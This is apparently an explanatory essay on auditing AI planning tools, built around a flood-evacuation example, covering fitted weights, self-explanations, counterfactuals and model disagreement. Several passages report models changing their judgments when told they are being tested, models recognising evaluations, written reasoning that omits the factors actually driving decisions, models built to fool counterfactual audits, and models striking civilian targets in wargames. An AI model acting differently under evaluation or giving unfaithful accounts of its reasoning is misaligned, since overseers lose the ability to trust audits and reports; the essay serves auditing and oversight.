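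The 61% match rate is hard to interpret. In about a fifth of cases, the equation predicted the wrong choice, so its decisive attribute favoured the option the model had turned down and a match was hardly possible. In the remaining cases, the match rate must have been around three in four. But an option was usually ahead on only one or two of the four attributes, so a model that named one of its choice's advantages at random would probably match more than half the time. The named attribute also differed from the fitted one more often when the two most influential attributes were nearly level (42% of cases) than when one clearly stood out (11%).

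Freedman and Toni ran a more informative test on 314 cases in which the named and fitted attributes differed, deleting one or the other from the prompt. Deleting the fitted attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named one. So the fitted weight is the better guide when the two conflict, though the named attribute still matters. These cases came from only three combinations of model and subject.

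Freedman and Toni also tried asking for a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute. When they reworded or repeated the question, the top-scored attribute was more consistent than the named one (agreement of 0.69 compared with 0.62), but it matched the fitted attribute no more often, at 61.3%. A vendor who shows that a tool always gives the same reasons has therefore not shown that those reasons are accurate.

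### One sentence about a test

An audit can also change the weights it measures. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt set each of five factors to low or high, giving 32 scenarios. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the plain prompt and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

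The extra sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The probability of success had the largest effect on ratings for 17 of the 20 models with the plain prompt, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 of them once the sentence was added.

The table shows the size of each factor's effect across all the models, in standard deviations of a model's ratings, and each effect's share of the total.

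| Factor | Effect, plain prompt | Effect, extra sentence | Share, plain prompt | Share, extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 | 36% | 36% |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 | 26% | 41% |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 | 19% | 14% |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 | 10% | 6% |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 | 9% | 4% |

Chupilkin infers that the models mostly stopped responding to reasons for war, because the effects of success and domestic support fell while the rise for civilian victims was within the margin of error. The same numbers, expressed as shares, also fit a different description, in which success kept its weight and civilian victims gained. A ranking depends only on the ratios between weights, and the ratio that matters most here, between success and civilian casualties, crossed 1. A high chance of success outweighed high civilian casualties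 by 1.14 to 0.81 before the extra sentence was added, but not after.

The sentence may have worked as an instruction. A human planner who heard that the exercise was about human values would probably also dwell on civilians, without any deceit. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were faking, and he notes that the design can't separate the effect of "tested" from that of "human values". The cause hardly matters to an auditor. If the flood tool gives lives a weight of 0.6 when the prompt mentions an audit but 0.4 when the mayor's staff use it, the audit doesn't show the weight behind the plans the staff receive.

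Auditors should therefore run the eight invented plans through the template, documents and wording that staff use on a working day. It is worth running them again with an announcement that this is a safety review, for a total of 160 requests, and reporting any difference between the two sets of weights.

A model may recognise a test even if the prompt leaves out the word "test". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether an exchange is a test doesn't reveal whether it recognised this while answering the original question. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that models may recognise some tasks as tests because they seldom face such high stakes in real use. If a planning tool is already in service, the reviewer can take last month's real requests and alter a few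 figures in each. These are harder to tell from ordinary work than eight tidy plans with scores of 40 and 80.

### What the choices leave open

Even unlimited choices may not settle the weights if the reviewer uses only the town's three real plans. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the plans score 74, 68 and 62. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which ignore cost entirely, they score 85, 70 and 55. The order is the same, and the scores are evenly spaced in both cases, 6 points apart in the first and 15 in the second. A model that ignores cost but chooses more erratically could therefore produce exactly the same pattern of choices as one that gives cost a fifth of the weight. The reviewer can't tell them apart without knowing how consistently the model follows its weights.

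This happens because the three plans tie under equal weights, so adding the same amount to every weight never changes the gap between two plans. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) gives the general condition for a related model of choice: the differences between the paired options must span every dimension of the weights. The eight invented plans meet this condition. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in a broader setting, several reward functions (formulas that score outcomes) often fit the same behaviour equally well, even with infinite data.

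A dominant criterion causes a similar problem, because when a model follows one criterion almost every time, a reviewer can learn hardly anything about the others from its choices. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which ran over 80,000 shopping trials on 17 models, found that a higher rating raised o4 Mini's chance of choosing a product by 81 percentage points. The reviewer needs some pairs of options that are equal on the dominant criterion.

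Labels such as "low" and "high" hide magnitudes. Chupilkin's models were given "civilian victims: high" without a number, and each could have assumed a different one, from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. The fitted effect therefore combines the weight a model gives to civilian deaths with the number of deaths it assumes. The effects show which factor moved the ratings most, but they can't be converted into rates, such as how much lower a chance of success the model would accept to spare a thousand people. A mayor needs such rates, so a flood test should give residents, hours and costs as numbers wherever the real plans do.

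The weights may also depend on how the question is asked. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a person's travel or housing preferences and asked about prices in two ways. If a model answers that the person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $240 for another, it should also answer that the first could cost $60 more before the person became indifferent. The models' answers persistently disagreed, especially between the two forms of question, and no single set of values fitted them. A reviewer who estimates weights from ratings shouldn't assume that they also apply to choices between pairs, and should test whichever form the tool uses.

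A measured gap between the values a model professes and the choices it makes can come partly from the answers it is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in concrete cases. When the models could also answer "depends" or "equal" in the concrete cases, many consistently did, and the agreement between values and choices fell to about zero or below.

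Finally, the model may change. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's choices shifted between products and it went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. That replacement was public, but *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found none that lets an outsider verify that the model being served is the one in its published safety tests. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document a name that customers can use to stay on one fixed version, and a company can point a general name to a new version at any time. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions from May 2024.

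In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap test for changes in a hosted model. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, and compare the probabilities of the possible replies with earlier ones. Doing this hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They tracked 189 hosted models for over four months and detected, for example, nine likely changes among 14 models at one provider, Fireworks. The test can't show whether the weights changed, since a change of hardware can also alter the probabilities, and only 23% of the models they could reach on a large marketplace return the probabilities. Where the test isn't available, the reviewer can use the most specific version name available, record it with the results, and rerun the eight plans before an important decision.

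### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The evidence is mixed on whether a stated reason, such as plan A winning "because speed is critical tonight", reveals the weights the model used. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers slipped a hint into the prompt. Models trained to reason mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. According to the same summary, these models still report their reasoning more faithfully than others, though far from perfectly.

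*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Otherwise, the model may keep reasoning for show long after its answer is fixed. A model probably needs written steps to calculate whether 40 buses can clear a valley by midnight, but not to prefer one of three short plans, so its explanation of a ranking deserves less trust than the arithmetic inside each plan.

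In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that change a decision without appearing in its justification. Their program made small edits to job, loan and university applications and recorded when any of seven models changed its decision. Adding a sentence that gave a loan applicant a minority religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, the written reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as prohibitive in one answer and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Such effects are small, and about a third of those the program flagged have confidence intervals that include zero. But in a close ranking like the flood's, a small unmentioned factor can change which option comes first.

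The best case for explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Eighteen models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted the answers for patients who differed in one or two respects, with and without the explanation. The measure is

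gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider couldn't guess.

Mayne and colleagues also found that 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one example, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should swerve. It chose not to, letting four men die, and explained that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve and killed the men again, so a reviewer who had read only the first explanation would have learned a false rule.

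### Is it worth asking the model?

One could argue that reviewers should ignore self-reports altogether. The choices are available, and the fitted weights predict them well. Self-reports are sometimes wrong, and they may do harm because the wrong ones sound as sure as the correct ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations made people both more accurate and more confident. A misleading explanation might well raise confidence too.

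Asking the model to explain its ranking can help because an experiment measures only the features it varies. The eight invented plans can reveal the weights on lives, speed and affordability. But if the model ranked plan A first because plan B's route passes a hospital, a regression on those three scores won't find that. The hospital might appear in the model's explanation. Asking also takes little effort, and the results of Plunkett and Mayne show that the answers are informative.

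So it makes sense to ask the model for its reasons before measuring its weights. The reviewer collects reasons from several runs and adds any new ones to the list of features tested in the experiment. A reason belongs in the audit report if changing that feature changes the ranking. For example, if the model mentions the hospital, the reviewer moves the hospital to the other route and asks for the ranking again. Features the model never mentions need testing too, starting with those that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the plans or the name of the officer who wrote them.

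A table of weights that the model prints can be treated as a prediction about its ratings. If the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, one point of speed should move the ratings as much as one point of lives protected. In the invented ratings, a point of speed moved them only a third as much. The staff should delete that table from the tool's output, because a mayor who reads it will think she is approving an even balance between speed and lives when the ratings give more weight to lives.

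## What does a counterfactual explanation show about the preferred plan?

A mayor who doubts plan A is more likely to ask what would have to be different for plan B to win than to ask for a table of weights. A counterfactual explanation answers that question. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one to anyone subject to an automated decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and adds that it would have lent the money at £45,000. The applicant learns what income would have changed the decision without having to understand the bank's model.

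### The nearest change

Many changes would reverse a decision, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. They keep the model fixed and search for new inputs x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the original inputs, f(x′) for the model's output on the new ones, and y′ for the output the person wants. The first term penalises any gap between those two outputs. The second term, d, is the distance between the old and new inputs, so it penalises large changes. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

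In the flood example, x can be plan A's three scores, f its lead over plan B, and y′ zero, a tie. As calculated earlier, plan A's 6-point lead disappears if its speed score falls from 90 to 75. The lead also disappears if only its lives score falls from 80 to 65, or only its affordability score falls from 30 to 0.

A tie may not be enough to change the recommendation. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, call a counterfactual weak if at least one of the best solutions has the property the user wants, and strong if all of them do. If plans A and B tie when plan A's speed is 75, the counterfactual in favor of plan B is weak, and the tool might still print plan A first. At 74, the counterfactual is strong because plan B is the only best solution.

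### Forcing the rejected choice

People who see a whole plan tend to ask about its parts. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three problems and collected 168 questions. About 90% of them had the form "why this rather than that?", and the most common kind was why the plan included a certain action at all.

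Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by replanning. Their program turns the rejected choice into a constraint, the planner solves the problem again, and the user compares the two plans. Suppose the mayor asks why plan A moves the hospital tonight instead of tomorrow morning. The reviewer requires a morning move and reruns the tool. If the best plan with a morning move scores 85 for lives, 75 for speed and 35 for affordability, its weighted total is 71. That is 3 points below plan A, because waiting loses 6 weighted points on speed and gains 2 on lives and 1 on affordability.

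Replanning with the rejected choice is fairer to that choice than comparing plan A with another plan on the list, because the planner looks for the best plan that includes it. The new plan may score higher than the original, since planners often stop before they find the best plan. The mayor may also prefer the new plan for reasons the tool leaves out. But both plans depend on the same data, so comparing them won't expose a wrong travel time.

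Replanning can also give an exact counterfactual. Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR*, prove this for programs that choose a set of items with the highest total value. Suppose a program assigns rescue boats to streets. Its best assignment leaves out Mill Street and has a total value of 120, while the best one that includes Mill Street totals 113. Mill Street's value would have to be 7 higher for an assignment that includes it to match the current best, because raising that value adds the same amount to every assignment that includes the street and nothing to the others.

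Korikov and colleagues exclude cases where the gap is zero, because it would be unsatisfying to explain that the rejected choice was just as good and the program broke the tie arbitrarily. A reviewer would want to know about those cases, since the order of the plans then doesn't mean that one is better.

Finding the nearest counterfactual can be much harder in more general problems. Engelhardt and colleagues needed up to a few hours for problems with 40 items. Checking a proposed counterfactual is easier, because the reviewer only has to solve the changed problem.

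### Explaining the trade-off

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain a plan by what it gives up. Their example is a robot crossing a building, with the goals of moving quickly, avoiding collisions and staying out of private rooms. For each goal, their program looks for another route that does noticeably better on that goal and that no other route beats on every goal. It then fills in a template that lists what the other route would improve and worsen, and states that the improvement isn't worth the loss.

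For the flood, the explanation would be that plan B's gains on lives and affordability aren't worth losing 40 points on speed. This is a value judgment, and the mayor can reject it.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the method on 99 people. Each received a set of priorities as prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with the explanations. The task was harder when the robot had planned with different priorities from those the participant was given. In these cases, a typical participant would notice the mismatch about 44% of the time without an explanation and 75% with one, according to the fitted model.

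Participants could take the robot's estimates of time and collisions as correct, but a reviewer can't assume that a plan's estimates are correct. A trade-off explanation will look just as reasonable if the speed score behind it is wrong.

### Facts and priorities

A fact counterfactual changes facts about the world while keeping the priorities fixed, and a weight counterfactual does the reverse. Reviewers can easily confuse them because both have the form "plan B would have tied if ...". The flood example has several of each, and the weight changes come from the earlier break-even calculations.

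| Kind | Plan B ties with plan A if | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Plan A's speed is 75, not 90 | Traffic engineer |
| Fact | Plan A's lives score is 65, not 80 | Rescue service |
| Fact | Plan A's affordability is 0, not 30 | Finance office |
| Weight | 0.12 of weight moves from speed to lives | Mayor |
| Weight | 0.086 of weight moves from speed to affordability | Mayor |

A number's position in the program doesn't show whether it is a fact or a priority. Engelhardt and colleagues sort counterfactuals by whether the numbers that may change are in the objective (the formula the program tries to maximise or minimise) or in the constraints (the limits every plan must respect). This distinction matters for the computation, but facts and priorities can appear in either place. In one of Korikov's examples, a hospital program gives a patient an appointment in three months because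 the case has an urgency of 3, and would have given one next month if the urgency were 5. Urgency multiplies waiting time in the objective, just as a priority would, but it is a fact, because a doctor can check it by examining the patient. A constraint such as a limit of 40 buses is a fact if the county owns only 40, but a priority if the mayor refused to hire more.

*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) gives a clear example of a counterfactual that changes a fact, in which a district would have got a facility if its population had been 10% higher. Anyone can check the population figure against the census.

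*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) lets the user specify which parts of a problem may change: the starting situation, the available actions or the goals. In one example, a delivery is impossible because the truck is at the depot and the driver is at a coffee shop with no way to walk back. Starting the driver at the depot solves the problem, and a phone call can establish where the driver really is. In another example, the user wants every plan to end with the truck back at the depot, and the solution is to add this to the goals. Whether that is a good goal is a matter of judgment that no factual check can settle. Because the user chooses which parts may change, a reviewer can request one counterfactual of each kind.

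There may be no meaningful way to compare the size of a change in facts with the size of a change in priorities, since 15 points of speed and 0.12 of weight have no shared unit. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, a survey of the field by Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), found no systematic way to compare other kinds of change either, such as adding an action and altering a goal. The reviewer should therefore report the nearest change of each kind and judge separately whether each is plausible.

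### Data or a decision?

A traffic engineer can check a speed score of 75 only after someone converts it to hours. Suppose the scale is linear, with a score of 100 meaning that everyone is out within 2 hours and a score of 0 meaning 22 hours. Plan A's score of 90 then means 4 hours, and the break-even score of 75 means 7 hours.

If the engineer is confident that the evacuation would take at most 5 hours, better traffic data won't change the recommendation. If the mayor is also unsure whether lives should count for more than speed, the staff need her to decide.

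If instead the last evacuation took 8 hours, and the mayor has said when asked in several ways that lives and speed count equally, another meeting about priorities would be a waste of time and someone should drive the route.

When both changes are plausible, the staff can start with whichever question is quicker to answer, but they then have to recalculate the other change. If new data lower plan A's speed score to 80, its lead shrinks from 6 points to 2, and moving 0.05 of weight from speed to lives produces a tie, instead of 0.12. A mayor who clearly favoured plan A might no longer do so after the new data.

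### Many true answers

All the counterfactuals in the table are true, but whoever chooses which one to report can influence the reader's judgment. A supporter of plan A can make its lead sound safe by reporting that its affordability would have to fall to zero before plan B caught up, while an opponent can report that a three-hour delay would be enough.

Leaving the choice to a formula doesn't remove the problem, because the answer depends on how the formula measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how far its values typically lie from their median, and then adding up the results. Across the three flood plans, the median absolute deviation is 10 for lives, 10 for speed and 30 for affordability.

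| Distance measure | Nearest change to plan A's scores that gives a tie |
|---|---|
| Sum of changes in points | 15 points off lives or speed, or split between them |
| Sum of squared changes | Lives 73.3, speed 83.3, affordability 26.7 |
| Sum of changes, each divided by the median absolute deviation | Affordability 0 |

The measure that Wachter and colleagues suggest selects the counterfactual that plan A's supporter would choose. On this measure, a 30-point change in affordability is smaller than a 15-point change in speed because the plans' affordability scores are more spread out. Entropy weighting gave affordability more weight for the same reason. Wachter and colleagues describe the measure as a first choice that users should adapt to the task, and they recommend offering several counterfactuals.

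Some programs choose among counterfactuals by ranking them. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) describes a program for smart buildings that discards changes the user can't make, such as to the weather, and ranks the rest on four criteria with TOPSIS, a standard method. The explanation therefore comes from a ranking that needs its own weights. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) states that when two counterfactuals are good in different ways, the choice between them depends largely on the user's preferences.

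Discarding uncontrollable changes makes sense for someone who wants to know how to get the heating to come on, but it would be a mistake for the flood. Nobody can control how fast the river rises, but the mayor needs to know if another half-metre would make plan B better. With only three criteria, the reviewer can list the break-even score for each one instead of choosing which changes to report.

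### Impossible worlds

A formula can also return an impossible result. Plan B would tie if its lives score rose from 90 to 105, but the scale stops at 100. Wachter and colleagues found worse cases when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They searched for the changes that would give a student an average prediction. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 or 1, the search raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. With their suggested distance measure, the same student's grades stayed at 2.7 and only the exam score had to rise.

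For Black students, the counterfactual included being white, which revealed that the network's prediction depended on race. An impossible change is useless as advice but can still reveal what a model's predictions depend on.

Other worlds are impossible in a less obvious way, because the search treats inputs as independent. If plan A's evacuation took 7 hours instead of 4, more people would still be on the road when the water arrived, so its lives score would fall too. Suppose each point lost on speed also lowers the lives score by half a point. Plan B then ties after a two-hour delay, when plan A's speed score has fallen to 80 and its lives score to 75. Changing one score at a time gave three hours, which overstated how much delay plan A could take before losing its lead. Wachter and colleagues defend treating inputs as independent for people checking their records for mistakes, since a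 typing error in one figure doesn't change the others. It is a poor assumption for a reviewer asking what a slow evacuation would do.

### Explanations built to pass an audit

Besides picking a flattering counterfactual, a dishonest designer can train a model to hide unfair treatment from an audit that relies on counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained such models on data about loans and violent crime. The auditor's search found that two groups needed changes of similar size to get a better decision. When the records of the favoured group were altered slightly, the same search found changes for that group that were 2 to 20 times smaller. The models were no less accurate than ordinary ones.

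A designer can shape a model so that common search methods, which start at the original inputs and improve them step by step, get stuck at a distant answer when a nearer one exists. Slack and colleagues found three changes that made the explanations more reliable: starting the search from randomly shifted inputs, searching over fewer features, and using simpler models. If a plan recommender uses only a handful of scores, a reviewer can skip this kind of search and try every combination of values on a grid. The reviewer should run the grid independently instead of relying on the vendor's explanation program.

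### Counterfactuals from a language model

When a language model ranks the plans, a user can ask it what change would have put plan B first. Researchers have tested such answers by making the proposed change and running the model again.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, did this with seven models. In one case, they asked Llama 3.1 70B to alter an arithmetic problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the altered problem was 22, and the model answered 26. When Llama 3.3 70B predicted people's incomes from census descriptions, its counterfactuals led it to the intended prediction 67% of the time in a new session and 99% of the time when it could still see its earlier answers. A reviewer who tests a counterfactual in the same chat may therefore get a confirmation that means little.

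Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how close the counterfactuals came to the smallest change that would alter the model's answer. They used problems with two to four inputs, such as predicting income from age and education, and ran every combination of values through seven models to find exactly where each model's answer changed.

When asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 was right every time, but on house prices it overshot by an average of 42% of the range of the data and proposed the largest house allowed in 46% of cases. When the models were asked for the smallest change, they usually proposed one too small to work. On income, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Random variation doesn't explain these failures,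 since 91% of those rechecked on one model still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

For the flood plans, an equivalent statement would be "plan B would win if plan A's speed were 5", which is true but useless. Replacing 5 with 88 would make the statement useful but false.

The newest of these tests is more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own verdicts would change. Each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from more capable models, but the models they tested were all fairly large, and the edits also had to be minimal. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text an edit preserved, but not how close it was to the smallest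 edit that would work.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to name the key evidence before editing it. The edits then more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the verdict less often. So an explanation can become more convincing to a human reader even as it describes the model less accurately.

All these models are older than those in use at the end of 2026, and newer ones may do better. Developers can also train models to explain their decisions accurately. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes rewarding a model when its explanation mentions an added detail only if that detail changed the decision. All of this is compatible with the 2026 finding by Mayne and colleagues that explanations help observers predict a model's answers, because a model may correctly report that speed mattered without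 being able to report how far speed would have to fall to change its choice.

### Rerunning the model

A reviewer can find that point by experiment. As with removing documents, one rerun isn't enough, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that even deleting a comma can change an answer. Suppose the model claims that plan B would win if plan A's speed were 75. The reviewer changes the figure everywhere it appears in the documents and submits each version 20 times, each time in a new session.

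| Plan A's speed in the documents | Runs with plan A first, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 90 | 19 |
| 90, with trivial rewording | 18 |
| 75 | 16 |
| 70 | 6 |

In these invented results, the model's claim is wrong but close, since plan A loses its majority somewhere between 75 and 70. The rewording has little effect, so the drop at 70 is probably due to speed. The reviewer can still use the model's own counterfactual as a first guess about where to start looking.

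Weight counterfactuals are harder to test this way because the prompt may contain no weight to change. The reviewer can add an instruction that lives count twice as much as speed and see whether the ranking changes. If the ranking stays the same even when the instruction makes lives the only criterion, the stated priorities aren't affecting it, and asking the mayor to reconsider hers won't change the tool's recommendation.

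## Does disagreement among models show that a ranking is arbitrary?

Rerunning one model shows how consistently that model ranks plan A first, but another model might rank plan B first. A reviewer can check by giving the same problem to an ensemble, which is a set of models or repeated runs of one model. The rankings may differ because of chance, different readings of the evidence or different priorities. Even when they all agree, the order can still depend on a weight that nobody chose.

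### Repeated runs of one model

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different rankings. The simplest measure of this sampling noise is the share of runs that put the same plan first. In the invented test of plan A's speed, plan A came first in 19 of 20 runs with the original documents, a share of 95%. With only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 75%.

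Another measure is Kendall's tau, the rank correlation from the CAPE test. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If two runs rank the three flood plans and differ only in swapping the top two, A and B, tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. On a list of 300 plans, the same swap affects one pair out of 44,850, so tau stays above 0.999 even though the recommendation has changed. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports this problem in rankings of prompts, where correlations were fairly high but the winner often changed with the random seed. A reviewer should therefore report the first-choice share as well as the correlation.

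Some tools build a ranking by comparing two plans at a time. Such a tool can contradict itself within a single run by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure this with

consistency = 1 − T / T_max

where T is the number of circular triples and T_max is the largest number possible for a list of that length. They had three small models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs on all four datasets, but it was the least consistent within a run on three of them. Each run used a different random 40% of the pairs, so some of the variation between runs came from the choice of pairs. If a tool has few circular triples but its rankings vary, more comparisons may be enough to fix it.

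Sampling noise can be small compared with other effects. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), repeating a prompt changed the share of savings that models told a household to put in stocks by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Changing only the household's answer about its risk tolerance moved the share by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares full reruns with reruns that only converted the same written advice into numbers again, and finds that most of the variation came from writing new advice. A reviewer who has a planning tool rescore the same written plan will therefore probably miss most of the noise.

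Open-ended answers may vary more than choices from a short list. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), five models gave inconsistent answers to the same crisis prompt. Their answers became more consistent later in the wargame, perhaps because fewer options remained.

A model can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) asked three models to pick the top 20 genes from a table of borderline results, using a statistical rule with a known answer. Each model picked the same genes in all ten runs. Overlap with the correct set, measured as the number of shared genes divided by the number of genes in either set, was 1.00 for Gemini 3, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5.

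### Equally accurate models

Even without sampling noise, the ranking may depend on which of several equally good models the developer happened to install. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity, meaning that models with almost the same accuracy give conflicting answers in individual cases. Their measure of it is

ambiguity = (1 / n) × Σ_i max over h in S of 1[h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i)]

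Here h₀ is the model in use, and S is the set of competing models whose error rate is at most ε higher. The last term is 1 if model h answers case i differently from h₀, and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of the n cases in which at least one competitor gives a different answer from h₀. A second measure, discrepancy, is the largest share of answers that would change if the developer switched to any one competitor.

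If four models each get a different 25 of 100 yes-or-no cases wrong, all four are 75% accurate. Switching between any two changes 50 answers, so the discrepancy is 50%. In every case, at least one model gives a different answer from the others, so the ambiguity is 100%. In real data used to predict whether people will commit another crime, including models up to 1% less accurate than the best one gave a discrepancy of over 17% and an ambiguity of 44%.

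For a planning tool, the cases can be past planning problems and the answer can be the plan ranked first. Suppose a developer has four versions that predict evacuation times equally well, and one of them is installed. If at least one of the other three ranks a different plan first on 12 of 50 past problems, the ambiguity is 24%. Testing more versions can raise this number but not lower it, because a problem counts if even one version disagrees with the installed one. A vendor that reports low ambiguity should also report how many versions it tested and how it set ε.

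When a commander reads only the top few plans, the measure should count only changes in which plans make that group. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, count how many cases a nearly equal model would move into or out of the top κ places. With κ = 3, a swap between first and second doesn't count. Using health-care data, they also found that choosing what to predict, such as a patient's costs or health, can change more selections than choosing among nearly equal models. The choice of target often reflects an unstated priority, so a developer who tests only versions with the same target may miss the larger source of disagreement.

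Models can disagree even when the differences between them are trivial. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of 20 medical image classifiers, varying only the random starting numbers in the last layer. In statistical tests, only two of the 1,000 copies performed significantly worse than the best in their group. Yet the copies disagreed on 1.2% to 50% of images, depending on the type of image and model.

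Lockfisch and colleagues call such predictions arbitrary because they depend on a random number. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) follows Creel and Hellman, who consider a model arbitrary only if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's purposes. By that standard, a model as good as the best available can't be arbitrary. This is reasonable for a hospital, because any of the 50 copies would serve it about equally well over thousands of images. But a patient gets one diagnosis, and the town has one flood to prepare for. If two versions are equally accurate on average and only one ranks plan A first, their accuracy gives the mayor no reason to prefer A, so the order is an artefact even if using either version was sensible.

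### Models from different developers

Models from different companies differ in training data, training methods and built-in rules. Comparing them can reveal larger differences than comparing copies, but can't show which of these factors is responsible.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 30 simulated crises with each of three models, varying only the region in the starting scenario. Meta's Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two thirds of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o in about a third and Google's Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. The model mattered more than the region, though the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance. All three models struck infrastructure with both civilian and military uses at similar rates.

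One model controlled all six countries in each simulation, so the runs soon diverged. Some of the gap may come from how copies of a model provoke each other rather than from how the model judges a given situation. The models are also old. Still, the results are another reason to repeat an audit when a planning tool's model is replaced, since the new model may favor plans that do more harm to civilians.

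### Why agreement is weak evidence

If five models all put plan A first, a mayor may feel that she has five opinions. She has fewer if the models tend to make the same mistakes. The effective number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has variance v, the average of n correlated errors has variance v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n, while the average of k independent errors has variance v / k. Setting these equal and solving for k gives the formula. Five models with r = 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more models with the same correlation can never bring the total above 1 / r, which here is about 1.7.

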